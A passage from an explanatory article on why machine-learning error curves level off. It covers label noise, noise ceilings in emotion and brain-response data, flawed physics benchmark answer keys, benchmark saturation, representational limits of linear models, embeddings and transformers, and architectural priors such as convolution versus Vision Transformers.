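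Ushio and colleagues use the formula to check estimators of the Bayes error on real data, where the true value is unknown. They replace a growing share of the labels with coin flips, which raises the Bayes error by a known rule, and measure how far the estimates fall outside the range the rule allows. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most datasets. On CIFAR-10, estimates from beta calibration, another popular method, fell about eight times as far outside the range as those from isotonic calibration.

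Randomly flipping a fraction *r* of the training labels does not change the best rule if *r* is below 50%. The probability *p* of a positive label becomes *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*, which is on the same side of one half as *p*, so the same class remains more likely. A flexible method that averages over many labels therefore still approaches the same limit, but more slowly, because the flips pull every probability towards one half. Where the two classes are almost equally likely, the method needs about 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many examples. This factor is 1.2 when 5% of the labels are wrong, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

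Label noise can raise the error of methods that don't average over many labels, however much training data they get. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of one training example, including any noise, so its error levelled off at 33% in the earlier example, where the best rule had an error of 25%.

One-sided mistakes are worse. Suppose that in the clinic example, before the blood test, doctors miss 30% of the patients who have the disease but never diagnose it in a healthy patient. In group B, 70% of patients are ill, but the records show the disease in only 49%. A learning method with unlimited records will therefore predict "no disease" for the whole group and be wrong about 70% of them. Its true error across all patients is 37.5%, against a floor of 17.5%. More records only make the method more likely to settle on this wrong rule. Better diagnoses for a small sample would help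 more, because they would reveal the doctors' bias.

### When a model can beat its labellers

A model can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data, because averaging removes random mistakes. Suppose each labeller is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. A model that takes the majority of 11 labels for the same input is right 98.8% of the time. Real training sets rarely contain the same input twice, but a model can average over similar inputs.

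A model can therefore score higher than the rate at which labellers agree with each other, so that rate is not a ceiling. Two such labellers, each right 80% of the time, agree on only 68% of cases (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). A perfect model would match any one of them 80% of the time and the majority of three 89.6% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites simulations by Richie and colleagues (2022) that reached the same conclusion.

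The advantage disappears where labellers share a mistake, as with the missed diagnoses. If they also labelled the test, a model that learned their mistake will score higher than one that gives the correct answers. To show that a model is more accurate than its labellers, researchers need a better reference, such as a later biopsy or a panel of experts.

For some tasks, no better reference labels exist because the labels are opinions. If the task is to predict which emotion a randomly chosen reader would see in a sentence, the best possible prediction is the most common answer, and it is wrong whenever the chosen reader gives a different one.

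### Noise ceilings

The best score that such disagreement allows is called the noise ceiling. Inoshita estimated it for GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 texts that people labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Each text has only 3.4 labellers on average, so disagreement often fails to show up, which makes the ceiling look too high. Careless labelling makes it look too low by adding disagreement that has nothing to do with ambiguity.

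With the emotions merged into seven categories, the estimated floor on irreducible error was 25.8% using the raw shares of labellers choosing each category, and 39.1% using an estimator designed for small samples. The classifier that Inoshita tested had an error of 38.8%, which is 13 points above the first estimate and about equal to the second. Across all the estimators and treatments of careless labelling, the estimated floor was between 0.38 and 1.03 times the classifier's error.

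A share above 1 would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor. Inoshita treats this as a sign that the estimated floor is too high, that test labels leaked into training, or that the floor and the score use different rules. To avoid one source of such results, the study splits the labellers of each text into two groups, estimates the floor from one and scores the classifier on the other, so that the floor doesn't fit quirks in the labels used for scoring.

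The only claim that held in every variation was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. Results from larger models were inconclusive. Four trained classifiers had errors between 38.2% and 41.9%, and the largest was no better than two of the smaller ones. Inoshita takes this as a sign that they had reached the lowest achievable error. That is true only under the higher estimates of irreducible error, and the classifiers might also have stopped improving at similar levels because they learned from the same texts.

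Noise ceilings also matter when the "label" is a physical measurement. Neuroscientists train models to predict brain activity from what a person sees or hears, and score them by the correlation between predicted and recorded signals. The recordings vary even when the person sees the same picture twice, so they present each picture several times. If the repeatable signal has variance σₛ², the noise has variance σₙ², and researchers average *n* repetitions, the highest possible correlation is

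$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2/n}}$$

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach is 0.45 with a single recording, 0.87 with the average of 12 recordings and 0.98 with the average of 80. A model that plateaus at 0.45 on single recordings might therefore already be predicting the signal perfectly.

A common method estimates the ceiling without knowing either variance by splitting the repetitions into two halves, averaging each half and correlating the averages. If this correlation is ρ, the estimate is √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)), which corrects for each half having only half the data. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, 2026) work out when this and other estimators are inaccurate. They compare their formulas with simulated recordings, where they know the true ceiling,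 and with three real datasets.

The split-half method assumes that every repetition contains the same signal. If the repetitions come from different people, or from one person on different days, part of the difference between them is real signal that a model could learn to predict. The method treats that part as noise and so puts the ceiling too low, though the error shrinks with more repetitions. When each person is recorded only once, for example while hearing a long story, scientists often estimate the ceiling by correlating one person's signal with the average of the others. This estimate is also too low, and when people's brains respond differently, adding participants will not correct it.

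An alternative is to include the person's own recording in the average. The recording's noise then partly correlates with itself, which usually makes the estimate too high, so some researchers have used the estimate as an upper bound. In simulations with differences between people, however, it fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight participants. Another method predicts one person's recording from a growing number of other people's, then extrapolates to infinitely many. Maier and colleagues find that this estimate also tends to be too low, and suggest that this is why published models often exceed their estimated ceilings.

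Estimates can also be too high. Noise that repeats from trial to trial, such as a slow drift in the scanner, is counted as signal. In short recordings with weak signals, researchers set negative estimates to zero but keep those that are too high by chance, which raises the average.

When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues advise reporting a range. If a model scores 0.40 and the ceiling is at least 0.50, the model has captured between 40% and 80% of the achievable correlation. That range is often too wide to show whether a model has stopped improving because there is nothing left to predict, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only 80%.

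### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, can have a ceiling below 100% even when every question has one right answer. If the answer key is wrong on a share *w* of the questions, and the answers are numbers or formulas that nobody could guess, a perfect model scores 1 − *w*. A score well above that suggests that the model was exposed to the answer key.

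*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of them right. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the specialists' solutions. When the specialists rechecked those solutions, they found and corrected subtle errors in their own work, and the model had been right in every case. The one problem it still failed, which no other model solved either, asks for an equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the expected solution takes some liberties with the wording of the question.

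Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, checked six existing physics benchmarks. Physicists reviewed 308 cases in their own subfields that had counted as errors or turned out to be flawed. They blamed the question or its answer key in 194 cases (63%), the automatic grader in 95 and the model in only 19. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equal value √6*P*/18. One question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

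After corrections, the scores of GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, rose sharply on the three benchmarks written by experts:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These increases aren't equally convincing. On HLE-Physics, the physicists reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had got wrong on every attempt, and they dropped the 86 they judged defective. The model's score was equivalent to about 96 correct answers before the questions were dropped and 91 after, so the rise comes almost entirely from the shorter list of questions. Some of the answers marked correct may also have been to defective questions, but the physicists didn't review those.

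On CMT-Benchmark, the physicists reviewed every question, including those the model had answered correctly, and repaired most of the defective ones instead of dropping them. This makes the rise from 61.0% to 87.2% much better evidence. For CritPt, they reviewed 56 of the 70 questions and worked out the answers themselves because the official key is secret. With their answers and grading, the model scored 82.6% on those 56 before they repaired any questions, so most of the gap came from the original benchmark's answer key and grading.

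Some of the remaining errors are real mistakes by the model. In one HLE-Physics problem, it found the right three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, on all four attempts, then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

### Tests that cannot separate strong models

Even with a perfect answer key, a test becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes but raises the score by one point, and on a small test chance alone can move the score that far. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Researchers who compare only the two scores need around 6,600 questions to tell a 90% model from a 91% model with 95% confidence.

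Of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and GPT-6 Astra solved 49, including all 46 that Opus solved. The models therefore differ on three problems, all in Astra's favour. If two equally good models differed on three problems, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for plateaus in 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest achievable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that limit, they call it stagnation, which better models may end.

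Their index takes the highest score *s₁* and the fifth-highest *s₅*, and divides the gap by its standard error SE:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 with very high saturation (0.9 or more).

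The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. For a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, this adjustment gives an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Without it, the index is practically zero, and the test separates the models easily. When they removed the adjustment, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order from most to least saturated changed little, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

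The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the highest score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Five models bunched together at 40% would look just as saturated as five at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example of a stall with another cause. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often fail in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, have tests that reject working programs.

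Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions were the most saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to help, but only four benchmarks had secret questions, too few to say much.

A test like this can make a learning curve look flat. Suppose a team multiplies its training data and halves its model's true error from 2% to 1%. The test has 1,000 questions, and 5% of its labels are randomly flipped. The measured error falls from 6.8% to 5.9%, but the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so the team can't tell the improvement from noise. Comparing the two models question by question is more sensitive. If the new model fixes ten of the old one's twenty mistakes and adds none, the models differ on only ten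 questions, and the test will usually mark the new model correct on nine or ten of them despite the flipped labels. Such a split would rarely occur by chance.

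## When is the model unable to represent the answer?

Some learning curves flatten because of approximation error: no setting of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes, produces the right answers.

### Four points and a straight line

The standard small example is exclusive-or. Each input has two numbers, *x₁* and *x₂*, each either 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. The four possible inputs are equally likely. Every label is correct, so the irreducible error is zero.

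A linear classifier computes *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + *b* and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. To classify all four inputs correctly, it would have to meet four conditions.

| Input | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | *b* ≤ 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | *w₁* + *b* > 0 |
| (0, 1) | yes | *w₂* + *b* > 0 |
| (1, 1) | no | *w₁* + *w₂* + *b* ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b* > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives *w₁* + *w₂* + 2*b* ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so every linear classifier gets at least one of the four inputs wrong, for an error of at least 25%. The classifier *x₁* + *x₂* − 0.5 reaches 25%, misclassifying only (1, 1).

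A program that memorises its examples and guesses on unseen inputs has an expected error of 2.8% after 10 examples and 0.16% after 20, while a linear classifier still has an error of at least 25% after a billion.

Adding the product *x₁x₂* as a third input removes the approximation error, because *x₁* + *x₂* − 2*x₁x₂* is 1 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no". The product lets the classifier express more rules. Unlike the blood test in the clinic example, it adds no information, since it is calculated from the other two inputs. A neural network with two hidden units (intermediate values it computes before its answer) can represent the rule without the extra input. If *s* is *x₁* + *x₂*, the network can compute max(0, *s*) − 2 max(0, *s* − 1), which is 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2.

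Training can also fail to find the best model in a class. If a linear model learns exclusive-or by minimising squared error over very many examples, its best fit is 0.5 for every input. Its yes-or-no answers are then wrong 50% of the time, even though a linear model can achieve an error of 25%.

"The model can't do this" can mean that no weights work at any size, as with linear classifiers on exclusive-or. It can also mean that no weights work at the present size, although a larger model of the same kind would succeed, or that good weights exist at the present size but training does not find them. Only the first two are approximation error. Researchers often present evidence for one of these three claims as if it supported another.

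### A floor that depends on the model's size

In neural networks, approximation error usually shrinks gradually as the network grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss with a formula for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

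$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*E* is the loss that remains with unlimited model size and data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which applies the formula to a different type of language model, labels the second term "model error" and the third "training error". These correspond only roughly to approximation and estimation error, because *E* includes anything that this kind of model gets wrong at every size, and the third term includes some optimisation error. A run that reads its text once takes fewer training steps when it has fewer tokens.

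Some invented round numbers show how the floor works. Let *E* = 2, *A* = *B* = 400 and *a* = *b* = 1/3.

| Training tokens | Loss with 10⁹ parameters | Loss with 10¹² parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 2.8 | 2.44 |
| 10¹² | 2.44 | 2.08 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.404 | 2.044 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 2.04 |

The smaller model's learning curve approaches a floor of 2.4, which is *E* plus a model error of 0.4. Going from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ tokens lowers its loss by only 0.036, whereas making the model a thousand times larger at 10¹² tokens lowers it by 0.36. A loss of 2.4 means the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 9% (as a geometric mean), and a loss of 2.04 means about 13%. The task is the same in both columns, so the smaller model's plateau came from its size.

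The same arithmetic explains why Hoffmann and colleagues advise balancing model size against data. If a team puts all of a fixed amount of computation into a larger model, the data term limits performance, and if it puts it all into more data, the model term does. They estimated that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model trained with about the same computation but with four times as many parameters and a quarter of the tokens.

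The measured floor is much less certain than the invented one. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours and positions of points in a published figure, then fitted the same formula again. The last two rows of the table show the original fit and the new one applied to a model of Chinchilla's size.

| | Original fit | Refit |
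|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* and *a* | 406 and 0.339 | 482 and 0.348 |
| *B* and *b* | 411 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Floor for 70 billion parameters | 1.78 | 1.90 |
| Loss above that floor at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.14 | 0.08 |

According to the original fit, unlimited data would lower the loss of such a model by 0.14. The refit predicts slightly more than half that reduction. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the largest models and datasets in the experiments.

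The refit is more reliable because the original fit had a known fault. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the program fitting their formula had stopped too early, an optimisation error. The same fault made their confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have taken around 600,000 training runs. Rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text added further bias. Even in the refit, *B* has a standard error of 1,293, so the data term is hard to estimate precisely.

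The formula also assumes that model size and the amount of data have separate effects. If that were exactly right, a small model and a large one would need the same number of tokens to come within a given distance of their floors. *Skaling* (2026) compares this formula with one in which size and data interact. On one collection of training runs, the interacting formula's prediction error was about a third as large when extrapolating in model size and less than half as large when extrapolating in data. For the most distant extrapolations, the two formulas' errors were almost equal, at 2.32 and 2.46. The choice of formula affects the estimated height of the size-dependent floor, but not whether the floor exists.

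### One vector per document

Mathematicians can prove a limit for the many search systems that use an embedding model, which turns each document into a vector of *d* numbers. The system stores these vectors, turns each query into a vector also of *d* numbers, and returns the *k* documents whose vectors have the highest inner product with the query's vector.

In two dimensions, vectors of length one lie on a circle, and a query returns the documents closest to it around the circle. If four documents sit at the corners of a square, a query can return any two neighbouring corners as its top two, but never two opposite corners. This is the exclusive-or problem again, because a query vector with a cut-off score is a linear classifier of documents, and exclusive-or requires separating the opposite corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the other two. With 100 documents on the circle, only 100 of the 4,950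 possible pairs can be the top two.

In general, vectors of *d* dimensions cannot separate every possible set of documents from the rest once there are more than *d* + 1 documents, a result cited in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026). This result covers sets of every size, including half the collection, but most searches need only a few documents. If no query has more than *k* relevant documents, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, so five are enough for pairs. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem, which dates from 1985.

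Those five-dimensional vectors would be useless in practice, because relevant and irrelevant documents get almost identical scores. For pairs from 50,000 documents, the construction guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹, while 32-bit floating-point numbers carry about seven significant digits. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, therefore require every relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one, where γ is the margin.

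Their proof counts query vectors. Take two different sets of *k* documents, *S* and *T*, and suppose that document *i* is only in *S* and document *j* only in *T*. The query for *S* must score *i* above *j* by 2γ, and the query for *T* must score *j* above *i* by 2γ. Since the two document vectors are at most 2 apart, the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

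$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

where *n* is the number of documents and the left side is the number of possible sets. With γ = 0.1, a million documents need at least 12 dimensions for pairs and 52 for sets of ten.

Bangachev and colleagues proved that the largest possible margin for result sets of *k* documents is about 1/(2√*k*). In a collection of *n* documents, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is necessary and sufficient to get close to that margin. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows slowly with the size of the collection but almost in proportion to the size of the result sets. Extra dimensions cannot raise the largest possible margin. For sets of 100 documents it is about 0.05, so no embedding of any length could return all such sets with a margin of 0.1.

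Weller and colleagues then looked for the limit by experiment. They dropped the embedding model and let an optimiser adjust the document and query vectors directly, using the right answers for every possible pair. No real model has this advantage, so they argued that if the optimiser failed, any embedding model would too. For each *d*, they added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. That happened at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fitted to these points predicts a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions.

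The argument fails because the experiment still involves training. Weller and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss function, in which the relevant documents compete with all the others for a share of probability. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the test with a sigmoid loss, which treats each pairing of a query and a document as a separate yes-or-no question. About five dimensions were then enough, almost regardless of the number of documents. The original experiment therefore measured the limits of one training method, and its extrapolation to millions of documents is weak evidence about what vectors can represent.

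### Why real systems fail

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT to test real systems. It contains 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?", each with exactly two right answers. The answers cover nearly every pair from a group of 46 profiles. The table shows the share of right answers that appear in the first 2 and the first 100 results.

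| System | How it represents a document | First 2 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | one vector, 3,072 dimensions | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | counts of matching words | 85.7% | 93.6% |

These scores are very low for such simple questions, and Weller and colleagues attribute them to the limited number of dimensions. Within each system, longer vectors tended to score higher. But in their experiment with freely adjusted vectors, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the systems in the table have thousands. When they trained an embedding model on the test questions themselves, it found 96.5% of the right answers in its first two results with 1,024 dimensions and 85.5%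 with only 32, so good weights exist, at least for these questions.

*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT in principle. It traces much of the failure to unfamiliar data, since LIMIT's documents are long lists of unrelated likes, unlike most real documents. After further training on similar data, the share of right answers that models found in their first ten results rose from about 1% to about 40% for single-vector models, and from 40% to 98% for models with one vector per token. Weller and colleagues had seen a single-vector model rise to only 2.8%, but they had trained it on questions about attributes that were absent from the test.

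In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured the two possible causes separately. They kept a system's document vectors fixed and used an algorithm to search for the best query vector for each question. Putting the relevant documents first is a linear separation problem, so this step needs no neural network. They then trained the query encoder, which turns queries into vectors, and compared the results. The table gives the share of right answers for Qwen3 Embedding when the system returns exactly as many documents as are relevant.

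| Dataset | Best query vectors found, new queries | Trained model, training queries | Trained model, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
| Economics questions | 99.9% | 99.5% | 27.6% |
| Scientific claims | 100% | 100% | 76.6% |
| Covid-19 research | 73.7% | 58.3% | 47.0% |

A perfect score on LIMIT is possible with the stored vectors, and the trained model achieves one on the 700 queries it was trained on. But it fails on nearly all new queries, so the dimension of the vectors cannot be the cause. Much of the gap is probably estimation error, since 700 queries are few (the economics dataset had only 72), and more queries might narrow it. Wikum and colleagues did not measure a learning curve, and they acknowledge that their training set-up accounts for part of the gap.

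Geometry may matter for the Covid-19 dataset, where a query has almost 500 relevant documents on average. The best vectors the algorithm found reached only 73.7%, and 49.3% with a smaller model's 768-dimensional vectors. Both figures are lower bounds, because a better search might find better vectors.

Single vectors do have proven limits on other tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs retrieval tasks for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while representations with several vectors per document need only polynomial size. It also notes that Weller and colleagues' theory does not show that LIMIT itself needs many dimensions.

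### What one pass through a transformer cannot compute

Most language models are transformers, which predict the next token by passing all the input tokens through a fixed number of layers. Some problems seem to need more consecutive steps than those layers can provide.

One task is to decide whether five cups in a row end up in their original order after a list of *n* shuffles. A person can solve this by tracking the cups one shuffle at a time. A parallel machine can be faster by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

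Complexity theorists describe such problems with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, where depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, and a gate may take any number of inputs and output their majority. In NC¹, each gate has a limited number of inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the cup method requires.

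One pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of layers is fixed, the context length is polynomial in *n*, and each number in the computation has a bit length proportional to log *n*. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal established this in 2023, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) cites a later result that a TC⁰ function can approximate the output of a transformer with softmax attention, the standard kind, with exponentially small error.

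The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, meaning that a TC⁰ solution to it would give one for every problem in NC¹. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) explains that a transformer of fixed depth therefore cannot solve it for lists of every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. The same limit applies to deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected.

This limit rests on the assumption that the two classes differ. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls that assumption a widely believed conjecture, and as of late 2026 nobody has proved or refuted it. If the classes were equal, a constant-depth method for tracking the cups would exist. The proofs for exclusive-or and for vectors with a margin need no such assumption.

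The theorem also concerns lists of unlimited length. For lists of ten shuffles, a large enough transformer can represent the answer in one pass, so a flat learning curve on lists that short would need another explanation. If the lists were too long for a given model, its error would level off no matter how many solved examples it received.

Step-by-step output, known as chain of thought, removes the limit. The model writes the order of the cups after each shuffle, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model makes more passes when there are more shuffles. Other changes to the model help less or not at all.

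| Change | Can it take the model beyond TC⁰? |
|---|---|
| Wider layers, same number of layers | No, unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in *n* |
| About log *n* written steps | No |
| Polynomially many written steps | Yes, if the conjecture holds |
| About log *n* layers | Probably |

The width and depth results come from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), which gets the extra depth by running the same layers repeatedly. According to the 2025 work on chain-of-thought reasoning, even a two-layer transformer can express any circuit of polynomial size if it writes enough steps. So the claim that no weights work for the cup problem is true only when the model must answer without writing out its work.

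### When good weights exist but training misses them

Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task on which training fails even though a small network could solve it perfectly. The task uses parity, which extends exclusive-or to many inputs. The parity of a set of keywords is 1 if an odd number of them appear in the query and 0 otherwise. Each document has a code of several bits, and each bit of the right document's code is the parity of a hidden subset of the query's keywords. A network with one hidden layer can compute all these parities, so the approximation error is zero. The irreducible error is also zero.

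The theorem concerns learners that use their training data only through averages over many examples, each accurate to within a small tolerance. Gradient descent is one such learner under certain conditions on numerical precision and the number of examples per step. To beat random retrieval, these learners need a number of averages that grows exponentially with the number of keywords. Wikum and colleagues chose a family of hidden rules in which any two point to the same document no more often than chance, so nearly every average is about the same whichever rule is true.

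The rule can still be recovered from the individual examples. Each one is a set of linear equations in binary arithmetic, and with 100 keywords, 200 examples almost always determine the rule completely. A computer can solve the equations by elimination in a fraction of a second. Wikum and colleagues describe the task as contrived, and real searches may contain nothing like it. On this task, though, a network trained on large batches would stay at chance level even with more than enough data, and so would a larger network trained the same way.

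## How do architectural priors change where a curve flattens?

An architectural prior is an assumption about the task that is built into a model's design. A correct assumption lets the model reach a low error with fewer examples, while a wrong one can leave it with a higher error however many examples it gets.

Convolution is the standard example. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, over an image and computes one number at each position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a grid that responds to a vertical edge responds to one anywhere in the image, and the network doesn't have to learn about edges separately for each place. The design assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears and that neighbouring pixels are related. It also needs far fewer weights. On a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, a 3 by 3 grid has 9 weights, whereas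 a layer that connects every input pixel to every position of an equally large output has more than a million.

A Vision Transformer makes fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them like the tokens of a sentence. Each patch can use information from every other patch from the first layer, and the network has to learn from its training examples which patches are next to each other.

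A prior that suits one task can be false for another. Suppose a network's design guarantees that rotating an image never changes its answer. That suits microscope pictures of cells, which have no right way up, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the network cannot tell the two apart. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up 20% of the cases, and the network gets at least half of them wrong. More data cannot bring its error below 10%, because the network cannot represent the correct answers, just as a linear classifier cannot represent exclusive-or.

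### Head start, slope and limit

Take a curve with error *E* + *Bn*⁻ᵇ on *n* examples. A prior can change any of the three constants.

If the prior lowers *B*, the model needs less data by a constant factor. Halving *B* when *b* is 0.5 means that the model needs a quarter of the data to get equally close to its limit, whether it has a thousand examples or a billion. If the prior raises *b*, the curve is steeper and the advantage grows with the data. If the prior changes *E*, the curve has a different limit, which matters little for small datasets but largely determines performance for large ones.

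A curve can flatten early because the model learns faster, so early flattening is not necessarily bad. For example, the curves 0.02 + *n*^(−1/2) and 0.02 + 9*n*^(−1/2) both approach 2% error, but the first comes within one percentage point of it at 10,000 examples and the second at 810,000.

The trade-off appears when a prior lowers error on small training sets but raises the error that remains with unlimited data. Suppose the rotation-invariant digit network has an error of 0.10 + *n*^(−1/2) and a more flexible network has an error of 0.02 + 9*n*^(−1/2), where *n* is the number of training examples.

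| Training examples | Strong, partly wrong prior | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| 10,000 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 100,000 | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1% | 2.9% |

The curves cross at 10,000 examples, where 8*n*^(−1/2) equals 0.08. A team that compared the two networks at 1,000 examples would choose the rotation-invariant one, which is 17 points better at that size, although its limit is eight points worse.

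Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, measured crossings of this kind on several dozen two-class datasets of about a thousand to two million examples each. Logistic regression adds up the inputs with fixed weights, so it assumes that increasing an input always moves the prediction in the same direction. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs and can fit almost any boundary if it has enough examples. Logistic regression tended to do better on small training sets and trees on large ones, often within the same dataset. Where the inputs carried only weak information about the label, though, logistic regression usually stayed ahead at the sizes available.

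### Convolution against transformers

The best-known claim that a prior causes an early plateau comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared it with ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks. They trained both on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of labelled images, and on all 303 million. They then froze each network and fitted a linear formula to its internal features for a small number of labelled images from ImageNet, a public dataset with 1,000 categories, and measured how well the formula classified other ImageNet photographs.

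A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but it did better from 90 million on. The same was true of a larger pair. Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that ResNets "plateau sooner" and that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" (another name for a prior).

The experiment does not rule out other causes of the flattening. Each curve comes from a network of fixed size, so a ResNet's curve may have flattened because the network was too small, like the billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example. Every subset was trained with the same settings, which kept changes in regularisation from affecting the comparison, but the settings were not tuned for each subset size. The networks were also scored on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, so the curves do not show error on new examples of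 the training task.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) improved on earlier convolutional networks by modifying an older one step by step to resemble a modern transformer, without adding attention. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, competed well with transformers on the major image benchmarks. Its designers pointed out that earlier comparisons had not separated the effects of architecture from those of training procedure.

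Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then gave convolutional networks a much larger training budget. They trained networks of increasing depth and width from a family called NFNet on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images. The budgets ran from 400 to 110,000 core hours on TPU-v4, Google's machine-learning chip. On logarithmic axes, the loss on held-out images fell along a roughly straight line as computation increased. After further training on ImageNet, the largest network scored about the same as transformers with similar budgets:

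| Network | Type | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
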